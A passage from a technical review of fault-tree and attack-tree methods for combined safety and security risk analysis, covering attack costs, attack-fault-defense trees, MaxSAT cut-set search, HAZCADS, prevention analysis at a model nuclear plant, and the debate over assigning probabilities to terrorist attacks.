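| Probability of random failure | 1 minus the product of the probabilities that each input does not happen | Product |
| Probability of the most promising attack | Largest input | Product |
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Smallest input | Sum |
| Time of the fastest attack, one step after another | Smallest input | Sum |
| Low, medium or high rating | Highest input | Lowest input |

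### What an attack costs

Costs are attractive because they describe an attack without a guess at how likely anyone is to try it. As an attack tree, the shutdown system is W + AB, where A and B now stand for attacks on the two channels and W for the takeover of the workstation. The tree omits the valve, on the assumption that it has no electronics to attack. Suppose that attacking either channel costs 40, in any unit, and taking over the workstation costs 50. The AND gate costs 40 + 40 = 80, and the OR gate takes the smaller of 50 and 80. The cheapest attack is therefore W, so the workstation looks like the first thing to protect.

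But the two channels are identical, and most of the 40 probably goes to finding a flaw and writing an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it. If the attacker can reuse the exploit on channel B for 5, then {A, B} costs 45 and becomes the cheapest attack. A defender who made the workstation impossible to break into would believe that the cost of the cheapest attack had risen from 50 to 80, when it was still 45.

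Adding up costs therefore contains an independence assumption of its own, which is that paying for one step does not change the price of another. The correct cost of {A, B} is

cost(A) + cost(B, given that the attacker has already done A)

The probability that both channels fail has the same form, and in both cases a tree with separate entries for A and B gets the second term wrong.

The remedy is also the same as for the power supply. The analyst can make the shared work a basic event, E, which costs 35, and add a separate step of delivering the exploit to each channel for 5. The cut set then contains E and the two deliveries, for a total cost of 45. However, an analyst who calculates gate by gate will still get 80, because E appears under both channels and the calculation counts its cost twice. Budde and colleagues therefore limit gate-by-gate calculation to trees in which no event appears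 under more than one gate. For other trees, the analyst has to find the cut sets first. Either way, the analyst has to realise that the exploit is reusable to get the right cost.

### Attack-fault trees

An attack may succeed only because a component has also failed. *Quantitative Security and Safety Analysis with Attack-Fault Trees* (Kumar and Stoelinga, 2017) puts random failures and attack steps into one tree and includes gates for events that must happen in a certain order. The method can find the most likely attack path, the most expensive failure or the expected damage, and can restrict each of these to a given time or budget. It can also find the attack step that most affects a result.

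This flexibility increases computing time. Kumar and Stoelinga translate each tree into automata, models that move from state to state as time passes, and the number of combined states grows quickly with the size of the tree. The software they used estimates its answers by simulation, which takes 100,000 or more runs to give reliable results. *Parametric analyses of attack-fault trees* (André, Lime and colleagues, 2019) also uses automata. Its method determines whether an attack exists with given costs and times, but leaves out probabilities.

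*Quantitative analysis of attack-fault trees via Markov decision processes* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, 2024) uses a simpler model and addresses the narrower question of how probable an attacker can make the top event at each level of spending. The result is a Pareto front, a list of strategies that leaves out any strategy if another is cheaper and at least as effective, or more effective and no more expensive.

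What the attacker knows turns out to matter a great deal. In Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg's small example, a system fails if either of two components is disabled. Disabling a component requires both a random failure, with probability 0.5, and an attack that costs 10. If the attacker has to act before seeing which components have failed, there are three sensible strategies:

- attack nothing, for a cost of 0 and no chance of success
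- attack one component, for a cost of 10 and a probability of 0.5
- attack both, for a cost of 20 and a probability of 0.75

An attacker who can see which components have failed before choosing a target attacks one that has already failed, if there is one. The attacker then succeeds with probability 0.75, at a maximum cost of 10 and an average cost of 7.5. The average is lower because a quarter of the time no component has failed and the attacker spends nothing. The maximum matters to an attacker with a fixed budget and one target, while the average matters to one who attacks many similar systems.

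The calculation uses the binary decision diagram, the chart of yes-or-no questions that gives exact probabilities for ordinary fault trees. The questions must follow the order in which the attacker learns things. Random failures happen by chance, but the attacker chooses whether to take each attack step, and taking the step costs money. This mix of chance and choice makes the problem a Markov decision process. The program works backward from the end of the chart, and at each question it keeps only the combinations of cost and probability that no other combination beats.

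Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg applied the method to a tree of 50 nodes for an oil pipeline that might leak. Cost here means the expected time that the attack takes. Of about two billion possible strategies, four are worth considering:

| Attacker's cost | Probability of a leak |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.0021 |
| 346 | 0.004 |
| 541 | 0.0538 |
| 546 | 1 |

The first row shows the risk from random failures alone over a year. An attacker gains little by spending 346, and one who can afford 541 will almost certainly spend another 5. The calculation took 80 milliseconds. No method can be this fast for every tree, because calculating even an ordinary fault tree's failure probability is intractable in the worst case.

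For the shutdown system, with the costs given earlier and random failures back in the tree, the method gives three strategies for an attacker who cannot see failures. Spending nothing leaves the probability of system failure at 2 in a million per demand. Spending 40 to disable one channel raises it to about 1 in 1,000, because the system then fails if the other channel does. Spending 50 on the workstation makes failure certain. An attacker who can see failures, and attacks one channel only when the other has failed, raises the probability to about 2 in 1,000. This attacker spends at most 40 and rarely spends anything, because both channels are usually working.

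The method would miss the attack that costs 45, though. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg adds up the costs of the steps and assumes the random failures are independent. The certainty in the last row for the pipeline also arises partly because a step in this model always succeeds once the attacker has paid for it. An analyst who thinks a step may fail can add a chance event to represent that.

### Defences in the tree

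None of these trees includes the defender's actions. *Safety and Security Dependencies for Gridshield* (Soltani, Ozceylan and colleagues, 2026) uses an attack-fault-defense tree, which adds defences as another kind of basic event, along with an inhibition gate that passes on a failure or an attack unless the defence is active.

Suppose that the shutdown channels accept new software only when someone has turned a key on the cabinet. The key blocks W unless an operator has left it in the programming position (event K). The cut set {W} then becomes {W, K}, and its probability cannot exceed that of K. If operators leave the key in the wrong position 1 percent of the time, the attack succeeds at most once in 100 demands, whatever the attacker does. That limit is still far above the risk from random failures, so the defence depends on how reliably operators turn the key back.

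In a toy example from Soltani and colleagues, a system has four minimal cut sets. One defence eliminates three of them. Another adds its own failure to the fourth, because the attack now succeeds only if that defence fails. The analyst needs a separate list of cut sets for each combination of active defences, so n defences require 2ⁿ lists. *Querying Attack-Fault-Defense Trees* (Soltani, Nicoletti and colleagues, 2025) describes a satellite ground service with eight defences, which requires 256 lists.

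Defences also break the rule in ordinary fault trees that an additional event never makes the system safer. An active defence is an event that makes the system safer, but it may create a new danger. For example, locking the front door at night keeps burglars out but makes it harder to escape from a fire.

The larger example in both works is Gridshield, a last-resort protection for power grids with many electric cars. A sender monitors the load on a critical piece of equipment and, if it is too high, signals receivers in the chargers by radio to reduce their power. The tree has a voting gate for the receivers because the grid is in danger only if enough of them fail. But an attacker who compromises the sender reaches all the receivers at once. The sender has the same role here as the workstation in the shutdown system.

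The 2025 work proposes a language for querying such trees. An engineer can ask, for example, whether jamming the commands to one charger is always enough to bring down the grid while Gridshield is active, or which smallest combinations of events include an attack on a sensor. No tool yet answers these questions automatically. The work also reports that large-scale attacks on Gridshield are unlikely without an insider, but this judgement is based on the shape of the tree, which contains no probabilities.

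### Searching for the likeliest cut set

In *Fault Tree Analysis: Identifying Maximum Probability Minimal Cut Sets with MaxSAT*, Barrère and Hankin (2020) search directly for the minimal cut set with the highest probability, rather than listing the minimal cut sets of a large tree and dropping the improbable ones. They use MaxSAT, a standard problem in computer science. In the version they use, each choice in a logical formula carries a penalty, and the program looks for a solution with the smallest total penalty.

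Their example is a fire protection system that fails if both sensors fail, if the water is missing, if the nozzles are blocked, or if neither the automatic nor the remote trigger works. The remote trigger may fail because of a broken communication channel or a cyber attack that floods the channel. The cut sets are:

| Minimal cut set | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| Both sensors fail | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 |
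| Automatic trigger and communication channel fail | 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.005 |
| Automatic trigger fails and attacker floods the channel | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 |
| Nozzles are blocked | 0.002 |
| No water | 0.001 |

MaxSAT adds penalties, but the probability of a cut set is the product of its events' probabilities, so Barrère and Hankin turn the product into a sum by giving each event the penalty −log(p). The sensors' penalties of 1.609 and 2.303 add up to 3.912, which corresponds to a probability of 0.02, and no other cut set has a smaller total. The search returns only this cut set, which accounts for about two thirds of the risk in this example and does not involve the attack.

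The search is fast. In a companion benchmark, *MaxSAT Evaluation 2020*, Barrère and Hankin solved 80 trees of 2,500 to 10,000 nodes on a laptop in 0.2 to 2.3 seconds each. A program generated these trees at random, with event probabilities anywhere between 0 and 1, so they don't look much like a real plant's fault trees. In more than half, the most likely cut set was a single event, usually an almost certain one, while in one tree it contained 1,041 events. The benchmark is good evidence of speed on large trees, but it doesn't show how useful a single cut set is to an engineer.

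With attack costs as the penalties, the same search would return the attack with the lowest summed cost. For the shutdown system it would return W when the true answer is {A, B}, because adding costs assumes independent prices, just as adding logarithms assumes independent probabilities.

### Building the trees automatically

All these methods start from a finished tree, and someone has to keep that tree up to date as software changes and researchers discover new vulnerabilities. Pekaric, Groner and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Safety and Security in Complex Systems*, automate part of this work with a set of programs called SAFT-GT. They tested it on a drone that might fly into a person. The programs work in five steps:

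1. Record which software components of the running system send data to which others.
2. List the software libraries that each component uses, with their versions.
3. Look up known vulnerabilities of those libraries in public databases and build an attack tree for each vulnerable library.
4. Attach the attack trees to a fault tree wherever the vulnerability could cause the failure in question.
5. Calculate the mean time until the top event.

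Much of the work is still manual. A safety expert draws the fault tree and marks the events that an attacker could also cause. Someone must also describe which components run on which computer. Pekaric and colleagues also wrote reusable pieces of tree by hand to connect a general event, such as "attacker floods the drone with messages", to a flaw in a particular library.

The drone's software had 21 components. SAFT-GT found 265 software dependencies and 77 known vulnerabilities relevant to the fault trees. A fault tree for injury to a person grew from 33 nodes to 1,845. Some of the growth is probably spurious, because the programs also searched the text of vulnerability descriptions, which produces false matches. A complete run took about 15 minutes, nearly all for listing the libraries and searching the vulnerability databases. Combining the largest tree and calculating its result took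 about 25 seconds.

Pekaric and colleagues also presented the approach to seven experts at a two-hour workshop. Six rated it relevant or very relevant overall, but six were neutral about its overall applicability and only one was positive. All seven were researchers, and they knew more about safety than security. They did not use the programs themselves, and they answered the applicability survey before the presentation on how the trees are combined. The paper's claim that the study confirms practical applicability is therefore too strong. Pekaric and colleagues also did not check in the workshop or the timing test whether the generated trees were correct, for example by comparing them with trees that experts had drawn.

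SAFT-GT takes a published score for how likely someone is to exploit a vulnerability and converts it into a constant rate, as if the vulnerability were a part that fails at random. A score of 10 percent becomes a mean time of about 285 days. Pekaric and colleagues do not trust the absolute results and recommend watching only how they change. (They write that a falling mean time to failure indicates a safer system, but it indicates a less safe one.) Changes may be misleading too, because each vulnerability's rate is independent of the others. In this model, an attacker who has just exploited a library in one component is no more likely to exploit a similar flaw in the next.

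## What does listing cut sets reveal about attacks on a real plant?

SAFT-GT starts from known software vulnerabilities and works up to the harm they could cause. Several groups of nuclear engineers in the United States have worked in the other direction, first listing the combinations of false signals and harmful commands that would damage a plant and leaving for later how an attacker could produce them.

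Youngblood and Le Blanc (2018), in *Adapting Traditional Logic Modeling Techniques to Address Cyberattack*, listed the cut sets for a small cooling loop. In their slides for the paper, they explain that this is in some ways easier than first working out how vulnerable each component is, and that the list also covers saboteurs who corrupt signals without a cyber attack. But somebody still has to check whether an attacker could carry out each scenario. They also point out that the first fault trees, at Bell Labs, dealt with false signals too.

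### False signals in a cooling loop

The loop is a textbook example from 1977. Hot nitric acid flows through a heat exchanger on its way to a chemical reactor. A sensor measures the temperature of the acid as it leaves the exchanger. A controller compares the measurement with a setpoint, the temperature the operators want, and adjusts a valve that lets in cooling water.

The analysis focuses on three information paths: setpoint to controller, sensor to controller, and controller to valve. On each path, an attacker can falsify what the equipment receives, what the operators see, or both.

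Damage occurs if acid flows to the reactor while it is too hot. An operator who noticed this could intervene, so Youngblood and Le Blanc add a second condition:

concealed damage = (hot acid flows to the reactor) × (every reading looks normal)

A reading looks normal if the true value is normal or if the attacker falsifies the display. When the acid is too hot, the true temperature is not normal, so Boolean reduction removes the first alternative and leaves only "the attacker falsifies the temperature display".

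The result is six minimal cut sets, which include these three:

- The cooling-water valve fails by itself, and the attacker falsifies the temperature display.
- The attacker tells the controller that the acid is too cold, so the controller reduces the cooling. The attacker also falsifies the displays of the temperature and of the signal to the valve.
- The attacker raises the setpoint and falsifies the displays of the setpoint, the temperature and the signal to the valve.

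In the failed-valve case, the attacker only conceals a random failure. In the other two cases, no part fails, and the controller responds correctly to false information. A fault tree that contained only part failures would omit the last two cases.

The falsified temperature display appears in all six cut sets, so a separate thermometer that the attacker cannot reach would eliminate them all. The thermometer would not keep the acid cool, but it would let the operators see the problem. We can conclude this from the list without knowing any probabilities.

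The cut sets depend on how operators behave. Youngblood and Le Blanc assume that operators will notice any reading that doesn't fit the others. They also used their own judgment to decide which readings would reveal an attack, and they say that a serious application needs a plant simulator to show how quickly the damage and the readings develop. They say their cut sets include "at least some" of the necessary falsifications. When the valve fails, for example, the controller would presumably keep calling for more cooling water, and an operator might notice that signal even if the temperature display looked normal.

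The choice of top event also matters more for attacks than for random failures. If a plant has two redundant divisions and needs only one, a normal PRA does not count the loss of one division as a system failure, but an attacker who wrecks it has still done expensive damage. But a tree whose top event was any damage or inconvenience to the plant would be mostly one OR gate with an enormous number of inputs, which would give an analyst little structure to work with.

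### Harmful commands from working equipment

A cooling loop is small enough for an analyst to find the harmful signals by inspection. For larger systems, the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) and Sandia National Laboratories developed HAZCADS, which combines fault trees with systems-theoretic process analysis (STPA), a method from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. McCrory (2018) outlines HAZCADS in *Hazard and Consequence Analysis for Digital Systems*.

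STPA treats accidents as the result of inadequate control, which can occur even if every component works as designed. The analyst draws a diagram of which people and devices give commands to which others, and what feedback comes back. For each command, the analyst then considers whether it would be dangerous

- if it is missing when the system needs it
- if it comes when the system does not need it
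- if it comes too early, too late or in the wrong order
- if it stops too soon or lasts too long.

A command that is dangerous in one of these ways is an unsafe control action. In the shutdown system, for example, a missing shutdown order is dangerous when the reactor needs to shut down, while an unnecessary one interrupts power production.

HAZCADS adds the unsafe control actions to the fault tree as basic events, next to the hardware failures that have the same effect. For example, a valve may be open at the wrong time because it is stuck or because a controller commanded it to open. The existing plant model is otherwise unchanged. The minimal cut sets fall into much the same three classes as Steiner and Liggesmeyer's: hardware only, digital only (unsafe control actions), and mixed.

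Williams and Clark (2019), in *Addressing Cyber Hazards in Nuclear Power Plants with Systems Theoretic-Informed Fault Trees*, tried this on a laboratory system in which a pump supplies a cooling tank and a valve regulates its water level. The tank drains if the valve is open and the pump is not running. From the published tree and counts, one can work out that the valve can fail in 4 hardware ways and 12 digital ways, and the pump in 3 hardware ways and 8 digital ways. Each cut set combines one valve event with one pump event:

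| Class of cut set | Combinations | Number |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hardware only | 4 × 3 | 12 |
| Mixed | 4 × 8 + 12 × 3 | 68 |
| Digital only | 12 × 8 | 96 |
| All | 16 × 11 | 176 |

(The text of the paper gives 120 digital-only cut sets, but that number does not fit the total of 176.)

More than half of the cut sets require no hardware failure. Williams and Clark also found 18 digital-only cut sets in which both commands come from the same device, either the operators' computer or a network switch. The fault tree counts the two commands as separate events, but they are practically one event for an attacker who controls the device, as with the engineering workstation in the shutdown system. An analyst who judges such a cut set by its number of events will overestimate how hard it is to cause.

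The list can also show what does not need protection. The laboratory system has a fan with its own controller, which appears in none of the cut sets. If a drained tank were the only concern, the analyst could leave the controller out of the security review.

Digital-only cut sets are the most worrying because the attacker does not have to wait for anything to break. Sometimes a design change can remove them. For example, Sandia National Laboratories' *ARCADE* (2026) describes fitting a relief valve in a simulated plant with a disc that bursts only under real overpressure.

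Williams and Clark report that pilot projects at US plants in early 2019 used HAZCADS to identify digital hazards behind a real reactor trip scenario. Sandia later applied the method to the emergency cooling of a generic boiling-water reactor, which consists of several connected systems. *Evaluation of Joint Cyber/Safety Risk in Nuclear Power Systems* (2022) reports that a successful attack changed the calculated probabilities much more in some systems than in others, so some deserve protection first. It includes a matrix of the dependencies between the systems and marks where a common-cause failure is possible, but leaves how an attacker could cause one to future work.

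The method has practical drawbacks. Wright, Everett and colleagues (2025) note in *Adapting Traditional Hazards Analysis Methods to Address Cyber Risks* that the detailed procedures for HAZCADS are proprietary and that the quality of an STPA depends heavily on the analyst's training. They also found that all six hazard analysis methods they reviewed, including these two, assume that safety controls work and that nobody can alter them, but an attacker may well begin by altering them.

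### Choosing what to protect

A list of cut sets for a real plant is far too long to read, and no plant can protect everything on it equally well. Top event prevention analysis is a way to choose which basic events to prevent. The analyst looks for a prevention set, a group of basic events whose prevention blocks every minimal cut set. At level 1, the prevention set contains at least one event from each minimal cut set. At level 2 it contains at least two, so if one protective measure fails, another still blocks the cut set. This resembles the traditional nuclear design rule that no single failure may defeat a safety function.

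Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa (2024), in *Allocating Performance Margin Using Multi-Attribute Top Event Prevention Analysis*, give a small example, a supply of compressed air. One compressor (C1) normally runs, and a switch (SW) brings in two spares (C2 and C3) if it fails. The air passes through shared equipment (A). If the air supply fails, a nitrogen supply (N) takes over. With the letters standing for failures, the top event is

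Top = N × A + N × C1 × SW + N × C1 × C2 × C3

To find the level 2 prevention sets, take the cut sets one at a time:

1. N × A has only two members, so the analyst must protect both.
2. N × C1 × SW needs two protected members. N is already one of them, so the analyst adds C1 or SW.
3. N × C1 × C2 × C3 needs N and any one of the compressors.

Choosing C1 in step 2 also satisfies step 3. Otherwise the analyst needs SW and one of the spares. The prevention sets are therefore {N, A, C1}, {N, A, SW, C2} and {N, A, SW, C3}.

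Every level 2 prevention set contains a compressor, but a ranking by importance would have given the compressors little weight. In this example N and SW each fail with probability 0.0001, A with probability 0.001, and each compressor with probability 0.01. The top event has a probability of about 1 in 10 million, nearly all of it from N × A. The Fussell-Vesely importance of each compressor is about 0.001, which is low only because there are three of them. If an attacker stops all three, the system depends on the nitrogen alone, and the probability of failure rises a thousandfold to 1 in 10,000.

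The example can also show how much protection level 2 gives. Suppose the owner protects N, A and C1, which then fail only at their usual random rates, and that an attacker disables everything else. The probability of the top event is now

N × A + N × C1 = 0.0000001 + 0.000001 = 0.0000011

or 11 times what it was before. The system still fails only if two protected parts fail, but one of them is a compressor, which is not very reliable. Level 2 prevention counts the protected events in a cut set and ignores how probable they are.

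Youngblood and Le Blanc applied the same procedure to a laboratory flow loop with 96 cut sets of three events each. One of the level 2 prevention sets has 14 events. Even if every event outside it occurs, at least two of the 14 protected events must also occur before any cut set is complete.

A cut set splits into several when an attacker can corrupt one of its components in more than one way. Suppose a cut set is A × B × C, and an attacker can corrupt C either remotely or on site. The cut set becomes two, one for each route, and protecting C means blocking both routes. The level 2 choices are to protect A and B, or to protect one of them and block both routes to C. If all three components have two routes, the original cut set becomes eight. The easiest of these for an attacker may well combine routes, such as two remote attacks and one by an insider, and separate reviews of network and physical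 security could both miss it.

### A model plant with 451 attack events

*Multiattribute Risk Analysis Techniques in a Cyber Security Application* (Blanchard, Youngblood and Diaconeasa, 2024) is the largest test of this approach. It uses a full PRA of the Grizzly Gulch Generating Station, an imaginary pressurised water reactor that combines features of several real plants.

The plant is imaginary, so it has no inventory of digital devices. As a shortcut, the analysis assumes that an attacker could make the plant's circuit breakers misbehave, since digital devices may control them and they affect nearly every system. The model has 308 breakers, and some can misbehave in more than one way, which gives 451 attack events. In 155 of these, a breaker fails to open or close when it should, and in the other 296, it opens or closes when it should not.

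The fault tree places each attack event beside the random failure of the same breaker, and several attack events can have the same effect. For example, if a plant loses its outside power, a breaker must close to connect emergency diesel generator A to its part of the plant. Two other breakers must first open to disconnect the normal supply, or the generator would be overloaded. The control logic keeps the generator's breaker open until they do, so an attacker can keep the generator disconnected by interfering with any of the three breakers.

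Blanchard and colleagues set the probability of every attack event to 1, because they saw no credible way to estimate what an attacker will do. The number of minimal cut sets for core damage rose from 36,000 to 7.5 million. The real increase is larger, because the original list includes cut sets with frequencies down to 1 in a trillion per year, while the new one leaves out any below 1 in 10 million per year or with more than ten events.

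With so many events certain, the total frequency of core damage no longer meant much. Many cut sets consisted only of an initiating event and several attack events. Blanchard and colleagues therefore used the cut sets to choose which breakers to protect, in three steps:

1. They looked for level 2 prevention sets against core damage, at first only for breakers that fail to act when needed. Where a cut set contained improbable random failures, the program preferred to count those towards the two required events. It found over 100,000 prevention sets, and the one with the fewest attack events contained 36 of the 155.
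2. They added the breakers that act when they should not. The selection grew to 149 of the 451 attack events.
3. They repeated the analysis for reactor trips, which are unplanned shutdowns that interrupt power production. They used level 1 here, because some of the systems that a plant needs to generate power have single points of failure anyway. This required 56 of the 199 attack events in that model, but 38 of them were already among the 149.

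The overlap in the last step supports their argument that plants should plan protection for safety and for production together. A plant that had already protected the breakers for safety would need to protect against only 18 more attack events to cover production.

To test the selection, they assumed that no protected attack event ever happens and that all the unprotected ones happen at the same time. They then looked at which unprotected events contributed most to the remaining risk, using Fussell-Vesely importance, and protected a few more:

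| Assumption | Core damage per year | Reactor trips per year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No attack events | 0.000009 | 0.58 |
| Only the prevention set is protected | 0.0003 | 36 |
| A few more events are protected (10 for core damage, 7 for trips) | 0.000025 | 0.65 |

Protecting a third of the attack events left core damage more than 30 times as frequent as in the base case. Protecting ten more brought it to within a factor of three of the base case. Sequences that begin with a very small coolant leak, a ruptured steam generator tube or a loss of outside power accounted for 95 percent of the increase in core damage. The main condenser and the high-voltage switchgear accounted for 98 percent of the increase in trips.

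In the compressed-air example, the first selection was not enough because a cut set can contain two protected events and still be fairly probable. Analysts can find such cut sets quickly with importance measures after setting the probability of every unprotected event to 1, because this removes the redundancy that would otherwise hide a component's importance. Prevention analysis and importance measures each compensate for a weakness of the other in this example.

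Blanchard and colleagues conclude that protecting a little over a third of the attack events is enough to manage both kinds of risk. With everything they added, the total may be as high as 149 + 18 + 10 + 7 = 184 events, which is closer to 40 percent.

### How much the result proves

None of the figures in the table is a forecast. The figure of 36 reactor trips a year assumes that 143 breaker faults are permanently present, which Blanchard and colleagues call extremely pessimistic. The assumption that protection practically always works for the protected events is optimistic. Because these assumptions err in opposite directions, Blanchard and colleagues say they cannot prove that the result is a bound on the risk.

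Another limitation of the core damage figures is that they still depend on how often initiating events, such as a loss of outside power, occur by chance. An attacker who can cause an initiating event, or who plants malicious software and waits for one, is not constrained by that frequency.

The study's most serious gap is that it did not analyse common-cause failure. Level 2 prevention is valuable because an attacker has to get past two protected events. If the same password or security software protects both, one weakness may be enough to get past them. *Top Event Prevention Analysis Using a Concept of Margin* (Youngblood, Blanchard and Diaconeasa, 2024), a companion report from the same group of engineers, explains the problem. A shared cause can reduce a cut set of five events to a single event, just as the shared power supply did for the two shutdown channels.

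The shortcut with the breakers widens this gap. The model has a separate attack event for each way a breaker can misbehave, as if an attacker had to deal with them one by one. In a real plant, one digital controller may operate many breakers, so an attacker who takes over the controller can misuse all of them, and securing it protects them all. The owner cannot work out from a list of 149 breaker events how many controllers to secure, and the best choice of controllers might be quite different from the best choice of breakers.

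The selected prevention set is also not guaranteed to be the smallest. The number of combinations grows so fast with the number of cut sets that no program can work through them all at once. In an example from Youngblood and colleagues, 100,000 cut sets with three ways to prevent each would produce 3^100,000 terms before simplification. The program instead adds one cut set at a time and simplifies after each. In the companion report, even the simplified result became too large, and the engineers twice had to discard the longer prevention sets by hand before the program could continue.

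That report extends the analysis to large early releases of radioactivity, which happen before people nearby have evacuated. Because the consequences are worse than those of core damage alone, the engineers asked for level 3 prevention. They started from the events already chosen for core damage and added what was missing. They found 27 cut sets that were one event short of the required three. One of these begins with a ruptured steam generator tube and has only two further events that anyone could prevent. This is useful whatever the probability of an attack, because it shows where the design lacks a third layer of defence. The engineers may decide that the two existing layers are strong enough or add another.

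Whether the protections are strong enough depends on how difficult they are to defeat, but Youngblood and colleagues acknowledge that their best measure so far of a plant's margin against cyber attack is the number of protected events in each cut set. By that measure, two breakers behind the same weak password count as better protected than one breaker that an attacker could reach only by entering a guarded room. One alternative they consider comes from earthquake engineering, where analysts sometimes judge a scenario by its most resistant component, the one that requires the largest earthquake to fail.

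For 2025, they planned tabletop exercises to assess how difficult specific attacks would be. Sandia National Laboratories' *Cyber Physical Tabletop Exercise for Small Modular Reactor Facilities* (2026) describes a related exercise that Sandia and Idaho National Laboratory carried out for a hypothetical small reactor. The exercise considered adversaries who might attack both the reactor's safety systems and the networks that support its guards, and who might also have armed drones. *Risk Informed Analysis of Cyber Attack Scenarios for Department of Defense Microreactor*, by Halley, Alzahrani and Diaconeasa, aims to find the smallest set of digital devices that needs priority protection in a mobile military reactor. It focuses on those in the reactor protection system, which would avoid the shortcut of treating each breaker as a separate target.

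## Can an attack be given a probability?

Blanchard and colleagues set every attack event to 1 because they saw no credible way to estimate what an attacker will do. Nai Fovino and colleagues had given each attack step a probability and calculated as usual. The difference matters a great deal for the shutdown system, because the takeover of the engineering workstation, W, adds its whole probability to the total:

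| Probability of W per demand | System failures per million demands | Compared with no attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 102 | 51 times |
| 1 in 100 | 10,002 | about 5,000 times |

Records of relay and valve failures don't help an analyst choose between the last two rows. The total depends mostly on W, the input with the least evidence, and hardly at all on the inputs that do have records. With W at 1 in 10,000, doubling the failure probability of both channels raises the total only from 102 to 105 per million.

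### The dispute over terrorism risk

Risk analysts have argued about such numbers mostly in connection with terrorism. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, US national laboratories proposed PRA to the new Department of Homeland Security as a way to assess terrorist threats. A common version uses the formula

risk = P(attack) × P(success, given an attack) × consequences

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010) defended this approach in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*. In the passages their critics quote, they treat a probability as a summary of what the analyst currently knows, and they see no fundamental difference here between an attack and a natural disaster or an equipment failure. They say experts can estimate the probabilities of attacks, for example by comparing how difficult the attacks are to carry out.

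Brown and Cox (2011) argue in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts* that attackers, unlike earthquakes, can respond to a risk assessment. Suppose experts rank five possible attacks from most to least likely, and the attacker learns the ranking. The attacker skips the top two because the defender has probably prepared for them, skips the bottom two because they look too unlikely to succeed, and chooses the third. The two attacks ranked most likely now have a probability of zero, so the ranking is wrong because the attacker learned it.

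An attacker who has no idea what will work might instead attempt whatever the defender's analysis ranks highest. The estimate would then come true because the attacker followed it, and a random ranking would have been just as accurate. The experts could have produced the same list in either case, so the defender cannot infer from it which kind of attacker to expect.

Keeping the analysis secret would prevent both effects. But an attacker can also learn things the defender does not know, and Brown and Cox show why this matters with a numerical example. An attacker can carry out only one of two plans. Plan A has a 30 percent chance of success and plan B has a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills 1 million people unless the defender has prepared for it. The defender can prepare for one plan, which reduces its deaths to 100,000, or for both, which reduces the deaths from either to 200,000.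 This attacker cares only about the chance of success, which the preparations do not change.

On these figures the attacker should choose B, so the defender should spend everything on B. But suppose that the attacker can find out in advance whether B would work. With probability 0.6 it would, and the attacker goes ahead. With probability 0.4 it would not, and the attacker turns to A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The expected number of lives saved is then

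- 0.6 × 900,000 = 540,000 if the defender prepares only for B
- 0.6 × 800,000 + 0.4 × 0.3 × 800,000 = 576,000 if the defender prepares for both.

Preparing for both saves 36,000 more lives, although neither plan has become any easier or harder. Brown and Cox also consider an attacker who can investigate both plans and prefers A if both would work. This attacker chooses A with probability 0.3 and B with probability 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42, and otherwise stays at home. The expected deaths in each case follow from their figures:

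| What the attacker can find out | Chance of attempting A | Chance of attempting B | Deaths if the defender prepares only for B | Deaths if the defender prepares for both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing useful | 0 | 1 | 60,000 | 120,000 |
| Whether B would work | 0.4 | 0.6 | 180,000 | 144,000 |
| Whether each plan would work | 0.3 | 0.42 | 342,000 | 144,000 |

A defender who doesn't know which row applies can choose the option whose worst case is least bad. Brown and Cox recommend this approach, called robust optimisation. Here that means preparing for both, where the worst case is 144,000 expected deaths instead of 342,000.

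They also infer from the last row that better information for attackers can reduce the risk, because attackers abandon plans they discover would fail. The number of attacks does fall, from 1 to 0.72, but the chance of a successful attack rises from 0.6 to 0.72, so the defender is worse off.

Every step in the example uses probabilities, so it does not show that they are useless. A defender who knew what the attacker could investigate would get the right answer by ordinary calculation, and Brown and Cox accept that analysts can model this with decision trees or game trees. The remaining disagreement is about a defender who does not know. Suppose only the first two rows are possible, and let q be the probability that the attacker can test plan B. Preparing for both is better if q is above 0.625. Someone who agrees with Ezell would ask the experts for q, but Brown and Cox would not trust the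 answer and would prepare for both.

### Which objections got an answer

Ezell and Collins (2011) objected in the same journal, in *Letter to the Editor*, and Brown and Cox (2011) replied point by point in *Making Terrorism Risk Analysis Less Harmful and More Useful*.

The letter argued that toy examples do not prove that the proposed methods would work at full scale. Brown and Cox answer that one counterexample, however small, is enough to refute a general claim. That is a valid defence of their criticism, but it does not show that their own proposals would work at full scale. They call better risk analysis "easy" and list established techniques, such as simulation and robust optimisation, but do not show them applied to a large system.

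The letter also called it an obvious fact that intelligence analysts consider what terrorists know. Brown and Cox reply that analysts cannot consider knowledge they don't have. An analyst therefore cannot claim to reproduce the attacker's own probabilities, but can still average over what the attacker might know, as with q.

The sharpest exchange was about expert judgement. Brown and Cox had written that expert forecasts of what other countries and combatants will do tend to be slightly worse than random guesses, citing Philip Tetlock's research on political forecasting. Ezell and Collins considered this unproven and pointed to a US military early-warning system for international crises, which had a standard of 80 percent accuracy. Brown and Cox replied by quoting an evaluation of that system, according to which a naive model could almost meet the standard using the recent past and a few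 facts such as population and terrain. A model that only projects the past forward misses every new outbreak of conflict. This is a good answer to Ezell and Collins's point about accuracy, but political forecasts are only indirect evidence about attacks on power plants.

The objection by Brown and Cox that PRA for terrorism assesses targets one at a time has less force against fault trees. The important question about an attack on a substation is whether it blacks out the grid, and fault trees are designed to answer that kind of question. Brown and Cox's points about attackers who learn and choose still apply, because those points concern the probability of W, which the analyst has to supply from outside the tree.

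### The attacker chooses the moment

The calculation at the start of this section took for granted that the reactor needs to shut down at random times. Suppose that upsets requiring a shutdown occur 0.1 times a year, or once in ten years. Without attacks, the frequency of accidents is

0.1 × 0.000002 = 0.0000002 per year

or 2 in 10 million years. Now suppose that once in 1,000 years an attacker takes over the workstation, disables both channels and then causes the upset too. Every such attack produces an accident, so there are 0.001 accidents a year, 5,000 times as many.

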